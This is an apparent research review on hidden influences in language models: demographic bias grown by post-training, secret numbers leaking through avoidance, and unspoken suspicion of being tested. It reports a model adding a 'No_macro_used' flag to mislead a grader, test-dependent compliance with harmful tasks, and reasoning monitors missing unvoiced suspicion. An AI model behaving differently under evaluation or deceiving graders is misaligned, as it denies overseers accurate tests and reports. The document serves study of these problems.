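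Some labels could be relevant to factual questions, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date. Using the labels is harder to defend for stories, where the education label shifted Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 points. On average, the models mentioned the labels 2% of the time when grading stories, compared with 10% for factual answers. Marioriyad and colleagues did not examine hidden states, so their study shows that the labels influenced choices without being mentioned, but not how this happened inside the models. Each result is based on only 100 pairs of texts, which is enough to detect a shift of 71 points but too few to interpret a shift of 4 points.

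### Base models and chat models

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the consistent preference for female and minority candidates may come from safety training that overcorrects for discrimination. They call this an untested hypothesis and note that testing it requires comparing base models with their post-trained versions. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) made that comparison in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*.

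Researchers tested 29 models on 177 occupations, which together cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates with varying education, experience, grades and skills, and made eight versions of each résumé that explicitly stated gender, race and disability status. Each model compared 70,800 pairs of different candidates and had to choose one from each pair by answering "1" or "2".

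The analysis is a Bradley-Terry model in which a candidate's score is a sum of weights for the person's characteristics:

log-odds(i chosen over j) = Σ βₖ(xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)

Here xᵢₖ is characteristic k of candidate i, such as years of experience, or 1 for female and 0 for male. The weight βₖ is how much that characteristic adds to the score. Ten pairs of a base model and a chat model built from it show how post-training changed the weights:

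| | Weight, base → chat | Growth | Chance of selection over an otherwise identical candidate | Equivalent in months of work experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 0.026 → 0.126 | 396% | 50.6% → 53.2% | 3.3 → 3.8 |
| Black | 0.019 → 0.096 | 413% | 50.5% → 52.4% | 2.4 → 2.9 |
| Disabled | −0.035 → −0.087 | 152% | 49.1% → 47.8% | −4.4 → −2.6 |

Growth of 396% means that the weight became about five times as large. The percentages are large because the base models' weights were so close to zero. The increase in weight raised a woman's chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical man from 50.6% to 53.2%.

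The last column, calculated from the published weights, suggests another caveat. Post-training also increased the weights of all the qualifications, by 235% to 352%. The base models had hardly responded to qualifications, and the fitted weights explained almost none of their choices. If post-training had only made these choices less random, every weight would have grown by the same factor. Dividing the demographic weights by the weight of a year of work experience cancels such a factor and leaves a modest increase for gender and race. Their weights grew by roughly 10% to 50% relative to the various qualifications, while the penalty for disability shrank relative to every qualification.

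Most of the amplification therefore comes from chat models using the details of the hiring task, including the demographic ones. This distinction matters for understanding what post-training changed inside the models, though it makes little difference to an applicant, because the effect on decisions did grow.

Wang and colleagues also examined hidden states. They changed one demographic label for the first candidate and measured how far the resulting change in the hidden state at the end of the prompt pointed toward answering "1" rather than "2". They then subtracted the base model's figure from the chat model's. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo-3, the difference was near zero in early layers. By the final layer, it was +0.267 for gender and +0.440 for race, but −0.083 for disability.

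This locates the change in the later layers, but the final-layer figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The direction toward "1" is the difference between the lists of numbers that turn the last hidden state into scores for the two answers, so in the final layer the measure is nearly the same as the label's effect on the answer itself. Like the fitted weights, the measure is also sensitive to how decisive the model is.

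Wang and colleagues suggest that Olmo-3's public safety training data may explain the difference between groups. Conversations advocating equal standing were 34% rarer for disabled people than for women or men as a group, and 40% rarer than for racial groups. This fits the behaviour, but with only three groups to compare, many other differences would fit it too. Retraining the model on more balanced data would test the explanation properly.

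### Hidden by post-training or produced by it

The refused IQ estimates were consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training leaves a model's knowledge largely intact. If this hypothesis were a complete explanation, a chat model's unstated influences would come from its base model, and post-training would hide or weaken them.

Wang and colleagues' results contradict this account of influence. The demographic labels barely affected the base models' choices, but their effect on the chat models was several times as strong. The direction of the effect is also hard to explain as copied from human hiring. In experiments with fictitious applications, human employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants, while the chat models selected Black candidates 9% more often. An auditor who checked a chat model only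 for the base model's biases would miss influences that post-training had strengthened or created.

However, the underlying information may still come from pretraining. A base model must already represent gender and race to continue ordinary text, and the base model's small preferences were in the same directions as the chat model's. Post-training may have taught models to act on demographic information they already had, as it apparently did with pleasantness in Berg and Kaiser's study, and may have slightly increased the weight of that information relative to qualifications.

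The study also can't show that post-training teaches models to conceal these influences. The demographic details were plainly visible, and a model that may answer only "1" or "2" can't explain its choice. Karvonen and Marks did let models explain their choices, but they tested no base models.

Giving the base models worked examples of hiring decisions in which race, gender and disability made no difference would help show whether the chat model's demographic preference came from pretraining or post-training. A few examples were enough to correct a small model's threshold on logic problems, and they might also get a base model to weigh qualifications properly. If its demographic weights then rose to the chat model's level, the preference would have come from pretraining, and post-training would only have made the model do the task. If the demographic weights stayed near zero while the weights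 for qualifications rose, the preference would have come from post-training.

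## Secrets that alter unrelated answers

In the hiring studies, telling models to disregard race did not stop it from affecting their decisions. An instruction can also create an influence that would be absent without it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put a random number into the prompts of eight commercial models and told them never to reveal it, hint at it or refer to it. The researchers then asked the models for ordinary things, such as a list of random numbers, a recipe or a trivia quiz.

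The researchers tried five direct requests for the number on each model, using four different numbers, and all 160 attempts failed. Some models acknowledged that they had confidential instructions, while others denied having a secret code.

The answers to ordinary requests still depended on the number. Using only those answers, a separately trained model identified every two-digit number in the test for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% and 44% of the four-digit numbers, respectively. For Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, its guesses at the four-digit numbers were no better than chance.

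These are the best results across many kinds of request. Answers to requests for numbers of the same length as the secret leaked the most, while recipes and other open-ended texts contained no detectable trace of a two-digit secret in any model.

The number was random, so nothing else in the prompt varied with it. Any reliable link between the number and the answers must therefore come from the number itself.

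### A gap where the number would be

Fairoze and colleagues propose that models reveal the number by avoiding it. Suppose a model has to hide the digit 7 and a user asks it for 100 random digits. A truly random list would contain about ten 7s on average, and only about one in 38,000 such lists would contain none. If the model's list has no 7s, the omission suggests that 7 is the secret, even though the model never stated it.

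Models favour some numbers over others, though. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, found that when open chat models were asked for a random number from 1 to 10, 7 was the most likely answer in 28 of 33 combinations of model and prompt format. Over larger ranges, the same models almost never gave multiples of ten. If 50 were missing from a model's answers, that would therefore reveal little, because the model would probably have left it out anyway, but a missing 7 would be noticeable.

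To measure avoidance, which they call suppression, Fairoze and colleagues compared how often a model wrote the secret with how often chance would produce it:

suppression = 1 − (share of the model's numbers that match the secret) / (share expected by chance)

For two-digit secrets, the share expected by chance is 1/100. Claude Opus 4.6 had a suppression of 0.63, so it wrote the protected number only 37% as often as chance would. A model's favourite numbers do not distort this measure. If its choices ignored the secret, the average share over all 100 possible secrets would be

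(p₀₀ + p₀₁ + … + p₉₉) / 100 = 1/100

where p₀₀ is the share of its numbers that are 00, and so on. The shares add up to 1 however uneven they are, so suppression would be zero.

### Does avoidance cause the leak?

The best evidence comes from prompts that also contained unprotected numbers of the same length. Guesses about unprotected two-digit numbers were right 0.1% to 1.7% of the time, where chance is 1%. Guesses about the number Gemini 3.1 Pro was protecting were right 54% to 62% of the time. Gemini never wrote the protected number, and Opus wrote it 2 to 11 times less often than the unprotected ones. Appearing in the prompt is therefore not enough to make a number guessable in this way.

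In some models, the trace was much weaker when the secret was one line in a file about the user and the prompt contained many other numbers. Correct guesses fell from 49% to 1% for GPT-5.4 and from 38% to 3% for Opus. A larger test with four-digit numbers still found a trace in Opus under these conditions, but guesses were correct for only 0.3% of the secrets, which is 30 times the chance rate.

Models that avoided the number more also leaked more. Across the eight models, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.95, meaning they differed only in the order of two neighbouring pairs. However, most of this agreement came from the contrast between models that leaked and models that did not. Among the three models that the researchers classed as leaky in this comparison, the correlation was 0.50, which is no evidence of a relation. Opus leaked more than GPT-5.4 although it avoided the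 number slightly less.

The correlation between avoidance and leakage is also partly built in, because avoiding the number makes an answer depend on it. A model that strongly avoids the number is therefore bound to leak information about it. The result for models with little avoidance is more informative, because they leaked hardly anything even though they could have revealed the number in some other way.

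Fairoze and colleagues also varied the instruction. The longest version was a formal policy that called the number the "protected value" and listed four obligations, while a short version just stated the secret and asked the model to keep it private. The table gives the share of digits guessed correctly for two-digit secrets, where chance is 10%:

| Model | Formal policy | Standard instruction | Short instruction | Line in a file about the user |
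|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.3% | 43.3% | 5.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 42.0% | 17.0% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29.6% | 23.1% | 24.1% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3% | 70.3% | 69.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

For Opus, accuracy rose from 0.054 with the short instruction to 0.643 with the formal policy. The lower figure is below chance, so the guessing model found no usable trace of the secrets there. Each figure is based on only ten secrets. The guessing model had also learned from answers given under the standard instruction, so it could have missed a different kind of trace under another wording.

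A more forceful policy for protecting the number made it easier to guess from the answers of Opus and GPT-5.4. That policy was also longer and more specific, so it is unclear which of these differences was responsible. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the number almost completely and leaked about equally under every wording.

### More leakage after post-training

The researchers repeated the test on four training stages of an open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think. Here they measured leakage by how much uncertainty about the secret number remained after reading the answers. If all 100 two-digit numbers are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The base model's answers left 2.91 bits, equivalent to about seven or eight equally likely numbers. After all post-training, 1.37 bits remained, equivalent to between two and three numbers.

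Supervised fine-tuning removed 0.98 bits. Direct preference optimisation, which followed, made almost no difference. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, and it removed another 0.52 bits.

Post-training thus increased the leak, but the base model already leaked 3.73 bits, or 71% of the final 5.27. These figures do not show whether the base model was avoiding the number. It had not been trained to follow instructions, so it may instead have repeated a number it had just read.

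The increase after the base stage may not come from stronger avoidance either. Ansari compared 15 base models with their post-trained versions, and post-training made the choice of numbers less uniform in every pair. Departures from more predictable habits are easier to notice, so the leak could grow even if avoidance stayed the same. Measuring suppression at each stage would help separate these explanations.

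### Traces beyond the missing number

The first digit of Gemini 3.1 Pro's eight-digit secrets was recoverable in every test. Avoiding the exact number cannot fully explain this. There are a hundred million eight-digit numbers, so a model would almost never write a particular one by chance, and its absence reveals nothing. The model's answers must have differed in some broader way, perhaps because it avoided numbers that started with the same digit.

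Fairoze and colleagues also tested 178 requests that real people had made to chatbots, with a single-digit secret in the prompt. They deleted every digit from the answers before analysing them. They could still identify Opus's secret from the remaining wording 61% of the time, and GPT-5.4's from the length of the answers 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they shuffled the secrets among the answers as a control, accuracy fell to about chance.

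Counting the digits in the original answers identified the secret 16% of the time for Opus, which is not reliably better than chance, and 70% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A gap in the digits may therefore explain most of Gemini's leak on these requests but very little of Opus's. The avoidance hypothesis does not obviously explain why hiding a 7 should change the wording of the rest of an answer. This result needs repeating more than the others do, because there were only 80 test cases per model and ten possible secrets, and the guessing methods had been trained on all ten.

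### Facts about a user

Fairoze and colleagues also tested whether routine texts by Claude Opus 4.6 depend on personal facts in the prompt. They used one invented user from CIMemories, a benchmark that combines profiles of over 100 facts with everyday tasks. For each of 15 facts, they used a trained model to predict from the finished text whether the prompt had contained that fact.

The trained model detected 64% of the facts that were present and wrongly reported 32% of those that were absent. If a fact is present half the time, about two in three of the model's judgements are correct. A language model that only looked for facts stated in the text detected 8%, with a false alarm rate of 2.4%. At the same false alarm rate, the trained model detected 14%, a modest advantage.

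In one example, Opus wrote an email to a performance review committee about changes in the user's productivity. The email mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, and both methods detected that fact. The prompt also included the fact that the user had read two books about adoption. The email never mentioned the books, but the trained model correctly judged that this fact was in the prompt.

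This test did not measure avoidance, and the facts may have affected the text simply by suggesting things to write about. Some of the detected facts were also plainly visible, and models disclose such facts fairly often. The CIMemories abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), reports that models inappropriately disclosed up to 69% of the facts tested.

### Secret words in stories

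No one appears to have replicated these experiments or published a reply to them. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the study in one sentence, but its benchmark tests whether assistants with long-term memory state private facts outright.

The closest independent evidence is Holtzman and West's *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), which gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A reader model then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one written with a given word. The secret word never appeared in any story, but for five of the models the reader was right 64% to 79% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the secret was "violin", for example, one story described an old stringed instrument and its bow.

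A stronger instruction told the models to avoid every theme and image associated with the word. For six of the seven, the reader then did worse than chance, at 25% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9% for GPT-5.4. Reversing the reader's choices for GPT-5.4 would give 91% accuracy, so the avoidance itself revealed the word. Told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and speeds down a highway. Only DeepSeek V3.2 scored close to chance, at 47.5%.

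The milder instruction had a different effect in stories than in lists of numbers. Without any request for secrecy, the reader identified the word correctly 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five models tested this way. Telling the models not to reveal the word reduced this for all four and made no difference for the fifth, Opus. The instruction pushes the model away from the secret in both stories and lists, but in stories it mostly weakened an existing trace, whereas numbers left no trace even when the model wasn't told to keep them secret. This is probably because a word such as "violin" suggests a subject for a story, while a random number in the prompt suggests nothing.

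*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports the opposite effect, in which models became more likely to write a word after being told not to mention it. If a model gave a secret number too often, that would reveal the number as much as giving it too rarely.

### The effect of the prohibition itself

The secrets in Fairoze and colleagues' study differ from a refused IQ estimate in two ways. They were in the prompt, where the model could draw on them at every token, while an IQ estimate comes from training. The prompt also told the model to protect one specific value, and the researchers say a general request to be discreet would not produce the effect.

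They also did not examine hidden states, so their results do not show where in a model the avoidance arises. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* examined hidden states in small open models. Probes detected a concept most clearly when the prompt asked for it, less clearly when the prompt prohibited it, and least clearly when the prompt did not mention it. But the study changed nothing inside the models, so it cannot show that those hidden states affected the text.

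OLMo would allow a better test because its weights are public. A researcher could give it two prompts with different secrets, say 37 and 52, and copy the hidden states at the secret's tokens from the first prompt into the second. If the model then avoided 37 instead of 52, those states would be causing it to avoid the number.

The case still matters for refused information because an instruction not to state something can itself change other answers. Refusal training leaves gaps when a model fails to recognise that a request touches on a restricted subject, but here the restriction also affected requests for random numbers that had nothing to do with the secret. Similarly, a model that has learned not to discuss the intelligence of roofers could avoid certain courses or comparisons when a roofer asks for advice, though no one has tested this. If it did, the prohibition would change the advice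 even if the model never used an IQ estimate to choose the courses.

Stricter secrecy would not fix the problem, because a filter that deletes the protected number from answers would itself create a gap. To leave no gap, a model has to write the number as often as it would if it had no secret. Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models to do this when the possible secrets form a small, known set, such as two-digit numbers. They do not know how such training would work for secrets in ordinary language, because nobody can list everything the model's answers would have to be independent of.

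## Unspoken suspicion of being tested

In the experiments with secret numbers, researchers put the unstated information into the prompt. A model can also infer something nobody told it, such as that a conversation is probably a test rather than a real request. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Here, saying that a model suspects a test means only that its hidden states represent the situation as a test, not that it feels anything.

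Developers test a model to predict how it will behave when people use it, and the prediction fails if the model behaves differently in tests. Post-training rewards answers that a grader scores highly, so a model may learn to act differently when a grader seems to be present. Suspicion of being tested could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. The model may go along with a harmful request that looks like an invented exercise, because nothing real is at stake, or refuse the same request if it looks like a safety test, even though it would otherwise comply. A model could also hold back in a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic raises this possibility in its 2026 Risk Report, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

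Developers usually measure suspicion by having another model search the written reasoning for statements about being tested. These counts can mislead. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* with figures from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 45.5%. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, so a count of unprompted statements would have suggested that the newer model noticed fewer tests.

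Asking a model afterwards whether it was being tested invites it to look for signs of a test that it may have ignored while working. Aranguri, at the interpretability company Goodfire, instead estimates, before a model voices any suspicion, how likely it is to do so. To find suspicion that a model would never voice, researchers have to examine its hidden states.

### Hidden states turned into text

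A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that works without labelled examples. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single hidden state and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state.

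Training minimises the average squared distance between the original state h and the rebuilt state ĥ. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of a state, and reinforcement learning favours those from which the reconstructor gets closest to the original. The researchers express success as

share of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average would give 0 and perfect reconstruction 1. For example, if a state is (3, 1), the average is (1, 1) and the rebuilt state is (2, 1), the squared error is 1 instead of 4, so the description has captured 75% of what sets this state apart. The finished autoencoders reached 60% to 80%.

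This objective does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of texts. Another Claude model wrote these summaries after being asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in the text. The researchers then checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry the information.

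### How often Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and had the verbalizer describe the hidden state at each one. A grading model then decided whether each description showed suspicion of a test. They counted a transcript as suspicious if at least one description did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

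They applied this to seven sets of alignment tests and nine sets of capability tests. In 10 of the 16 sets, more than 5% of transcripts showed signs of suspicion, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any. The model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts in only one set, a simulation in which it can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. For comparison, the method found signs of suspicion in 2 of 50 real transcripts (4%) from the programming tool Claude Code, and both were conversations about designing tests.

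Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the descriptions showed suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during programming, although the model never voiced it there. The rate was 26% on problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

The 97% agreement does not rule out many false positives, because one false alarm among 50 descriptions is enough to count a transcript. If the grading model wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions, and its errors were independent, it would count 78% of harmless transcripts. The low rate on claude.ai is much better evidence that false alarms are rare, since it implies that they occur in at most about 0.02% of descriptions of ordinary conversations. They could still be more common on test transcripts, which look more like benchmarks.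 The researchers treat the 4% rate on Claude Code as an approximate noise floor, but it comes from only 50 transcripts, and the true rate could be as high as 14%. A test set just above 5% is therefore not clearly above the noise floor.

The method can also miss suspicion. If signs of it appear at 1% of the tokens in a reply, a random sample of 50 tokens will include at least one of those tokens only about 40% of the time. In the blackmail simulation, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model's own written reasoning did. Replies there run to thousands of tokens, but sampling doesn't fully explain the gap, because even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not show it.

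### Invented details

The verbalizer sometimes produces false claims. When describing a state from a poem about a carrot and a rabbit, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims which recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. "This is a test" is a claim about the general theme, which is some reason to trust it. But the researchers could check only claims about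 the text, and they had no way to check a claim about what the model suspects.

The verbalizer could also add information that a hidden state does not contain, because it is a copy of Claude and can itself recognise a benchmark. If a state represents only a chemistry question with four lettered options, the verbalizer might add its own conclusion that the question comes from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept this possibility, but think it less likely than with a follow-up question, because the verbalizer receives a single state instead of the whole conversation.

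They therefore tested whether the measure moves in the expected direction. Rewriting the prompts of eleven test sets to sound more realistic lowered the measured suspicion or left it unchanged in every set, though several of the differences could be due to chance. Steering the model toward or away from a representation of being tested raised or lowered the measure in all six sets they tried. The steering check is the weaker of the two because the researchers steered the model at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the descriptions may simply have reflected the steering itself.

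These checks make it plausible that the descriptions reflect something about tests in Claude's hidden states. However, some of the descriptions counted as suspicion are fairly mild, such as one that called a task consistent with the format of SWE-bench. Recognising where a programming problem comes from need not change how a model solves it. By contrast, the suspicion in a description from a blackmail transcript, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", could well affect what the model does next. The rates do not separate these cases or measure whether the suspicion influenced the model.

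### A reward for even numbers

The same study includes a small experiment on influence, though it involves a reward rather than a suspected test. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd integer between 0 and 100. The system prompt, which comes before the user's message, contained one line of code that gave a reward of 0.2 for an even number and nothing for an odd one. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but with it the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

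The verbalizer's descriptions referred to the reward for even numbers and to a possible alignment test. To find out whether the represented reward affected the answer, the researchers took the description at the last character of the code and changed mentions of reward to penalty. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

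Here R is the reconstructor. They averaged Δ over five descriptions of the same token and added it, at various strengths, to the model's hidden state at only that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random vector added instead. All of its answers were still numbers.

In an earlier experiment, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a half-finished rhyme, and the model then often ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house". That edit might have directly made the new words more likely. The reward edit could not have worked this way, because it contained no instruction to write an odd number. It apparently changed something the model used to choose its answer.

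The edit may only have made the model ignore the line of code. Because the user had asked for an odd number, that alone would bring odd numbers back, even if the model did not represent a penalty. The random pushes show only that disturbance in general does not have this effect. A stricter test would have the user ask for any integer. The model should then avoid even numbers if the edit turned the reward into a penalty, but choose odd and even numbers in their usual shares if the edit merely hid the reward.

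The share of even answers depended on the size of the reward and on small details of the prompt, and the effect did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. The result shows that an unmentioned reward can determine an answer, but not how often this happens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a more natural case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. A task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts for repeated code. The model used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The verbalizer's output indicated that the model was reasoning about a grader and treated the variable as a way to mislead it, but the model's visible text contained no such reasoning. This is one transcript, and the researchers did not change the hidden states to see whether the variable would disappear. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises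 Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes on programming tasks prone to cheating. It also reports that this awareness affected how the model presented its work rather than the code.

### Models with a visible sign of suspicion

Ordinary behaviour has many causes, so it is hard to tell which part of it comes from suspicion. Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda addressed this in a 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) paper by training a model to do something arbitrary whenever it takes a situation for a test. The model adds type hints, which are optional notes on what kind of value a variable holds, to Python code. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, the main result was that steering the model's hidden states toward ordinary use reduced this behaviour.

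A researcher at UK AISI used a simpler model from the same project to measure how much of the suspicion goes unspoken. Hua and colleagues had trained it on invented documents in which evaluators like professional code with type hints and ordinary users prefer simple code. The documents contained no examples of switching between the two styles, so the model had to apply the information in them. It used type hints in about 70% of answers when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated, and in 12% when the prompt described ordinary use.

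With written reasoning, nearly all of the extra type hints came with an explicit mention of the evaluation. When the prompt told the model to answer at once without reasoning, it still used them in about 25% of answers. The researcher also tried to remove the spoken suspicion by resampling, which means generating a new answer until one no longer mentions the evaluation. About half of these replacement answers still contained type hints. The researcher's rough estimates divide the answers with type hints as follows:

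| Condition | Answers with type hints | Spoken suspicion | Unspoken, through the reasoning | Unspoken, without reasoning | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to reason | 70% | 60% | – | – | 10% |
| Spoken suspicion resampled away | 40% | – | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| No reasoning | 25% | – | – | 15% | 10% |

Reasoning can pass on a suspicion without mentioning it, for example by dwelling on professional coding standards. The equal split in the middle row, however, rests on the assumption that the part which bypasses reasoning stays at 15% when the model is free to reason. The results also depended heavily on wording, and most other ways of telling the model about the evaluation had much less effect.

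In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Montoya, Haskins and Adams resampled parts of the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The model based on Nvidia's Nemotron still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like contexts than in ordinary ones. In a smaller model based on Qwen3.5, the remaining gap was 65.3 points. The corresponding gap in the UK AISI study, also of a Nemotron model, was nearly 30 points, so its size depends heavily on the model and the procedure.

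These gaps show that removing every stated suspicion of being tested does not remove the behaviour. But training may have linked test-like prompts directly to type hints, in which case the model could follow the rule without representing the situation as a test. Montoya and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They trained probes to separate tests from ordinary use on material unrelated to programming, and the probes still worked on code answers whose reasoning no longer mentioned a test, with an AUC of 0.81 for Nemotron and 0.71 for Qwen3.5. The information was therefore present in both models. However, the probe did worse on Qwen3.5, which had the far larger gap in behaviour, so probe accuracy is not a reliable measure of how much the information affects behaviour.

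### Steering works where detection fails

Donnelly and colleagues wanted a model that infers from the questions themselves that it is being tested, which is a harder case than a prompt that announces an evaluation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answer whenever it takes a prompt for an evaluation, and not to mention this in its reasoning. The sign has no other connection with tests, so it serves as a label for whether the model took the prompt for an evaluation.

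The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU exam questions, 14.8% of answers to real users' messages and 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. A note in the prompt saying that this was not an evaluation reduced it to less than 1% on every set. The model thus recognises exam questions much better than safety tests.

The researchers then tried to predict the sign from earlier hidden states. They compared ten probes, 22 readouts from the Jacobian lens and a set of activation oracles. The Jacobian lens estimates the words a hidden state tends to produce, and activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about hidden states. Across four sets of prompts, the best of each kind had a median AUC of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 respectively. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the highest of many. On one set, built to contain cues of a test, even the best readouts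 were close to chance.

One of the failed detectors, a direction from Hua and colleagues' work on type hints, had a median AUC of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Yet it was the best direction for steering. Steering the model along it toward "evaluation" raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%. This is an extreme case of the mismatch that Sadeghi and Becker found.

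Donnelly and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders, so their results do not refute the rates for Opus 4.6. They do show that existing methods can fail when checked against a label, which the Opus study lacked. The label may account for some of the failure, because the sign comes at the end of a long process and a model may recognise a test after the probe is applied but before it answers.

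### What happens when the model voices its suspicion

Written reasoning can do more than report a suspicion of being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study for ICML 2026, examined this in a model trained to behave differently under evaluation. It used one kind of probe for recognising the situation and another for choosing the action, rather than a single direction for "test".

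Steering along a direction for recognising the situation made the model act more as it does in tests, without a proportional increase in stated suspicion. Most of the influence could therefore occur without the model stating its suspicion. The researchers also combined steering with ablation and found that stating the suspicion strengthened the change in behaviour. A plausible reason is that once the model has written that it may be in a test, it can use that sentence when generating every later token.

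This helps explain the results with type hints. Resampling removes the sentence and its reinforcing effect but leaves the information that led the model to write it. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would catch the cases where the effect is strongest and miss the rest.

### More suspicion does not always mean safer behaviour

People often assume that models behave better when they suspect a test, but the evidence is mixed. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing suspicion increased covert harmful behaviour and adding suspicion reduced it. However, Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing spoken suspicion had at most small effects on open reasoning models.

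The effect can even reverse. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, later published as *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models with 32 billion parameters. They trained probes on passages in which a model's reasoning did or did not voice suspicion. To steer, they added the probe's direction to some of the model's weights, rather than to its hidden states, or subtracted it. They then gave the models 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript, each in one version with a real institution and one with an obviously invented one. The table shows how often the models complied:

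| Model | Real: less suspicion | Real: unchanged | Real: more suspicion | Invented: less suspicion | Invented: unchanged | Invented: more suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 29% | 36% | 56% | 53% | 70% | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42% | 20% | 22% | 68% | 38% | 42% |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | 9% | 12% | 28% | 15% | 21% | 40% |

Increasing suspicion made QwQ and Distill-Qwen considerably more likely to carry out harmful tasks. It made little difference in Qwen3, but reducing suspicion roughly doubled Qwen3's compliance. A safety test that Qwen3 recognises would therefore make it look safer than it is, while QwQ could look more dangerous on the same test. Abdelnabi and Salem found no significant change in compliance on two other sets of harmful requests, which asked for text rather than a tool call.

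Steering also changed what the models wrote. Before steering, 18% of QwQ's answers to one set of prompts expressed suspicion. This rose to 58% when the model was steered toward suspicion and fell to 1% when it was steered away. The study therefore can't separate the effects of unspoken and written suspicion.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, another study for ICML 2026, suggests why the results differ. It distinguishes between two suspicions that Qwen3-32B voices, that it is being tested on its ability to follow instructions or that it is being tested on its boundaries. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it voiced suspicion of an ability test. To check whether the suspicion caused the difference, the researchers inserted text expressing one kind or the other at the start of reasoning that had contained neither. Compliance moved in the predicted direction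 for 10 of the 11 inserted texts.

Abdelnabi and Salem's results for the same model would make sense if the tests Qwen3 suspects on its own are mostly safety tests. Suppressing that suspicion would remove a reason to refuse, while adding general suspicion could introduce both kinds, whose effects would partly cancel out. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it shows why measuring suspicion with a single number can hide what matters for safety.

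### Does steering change only the suspicion?

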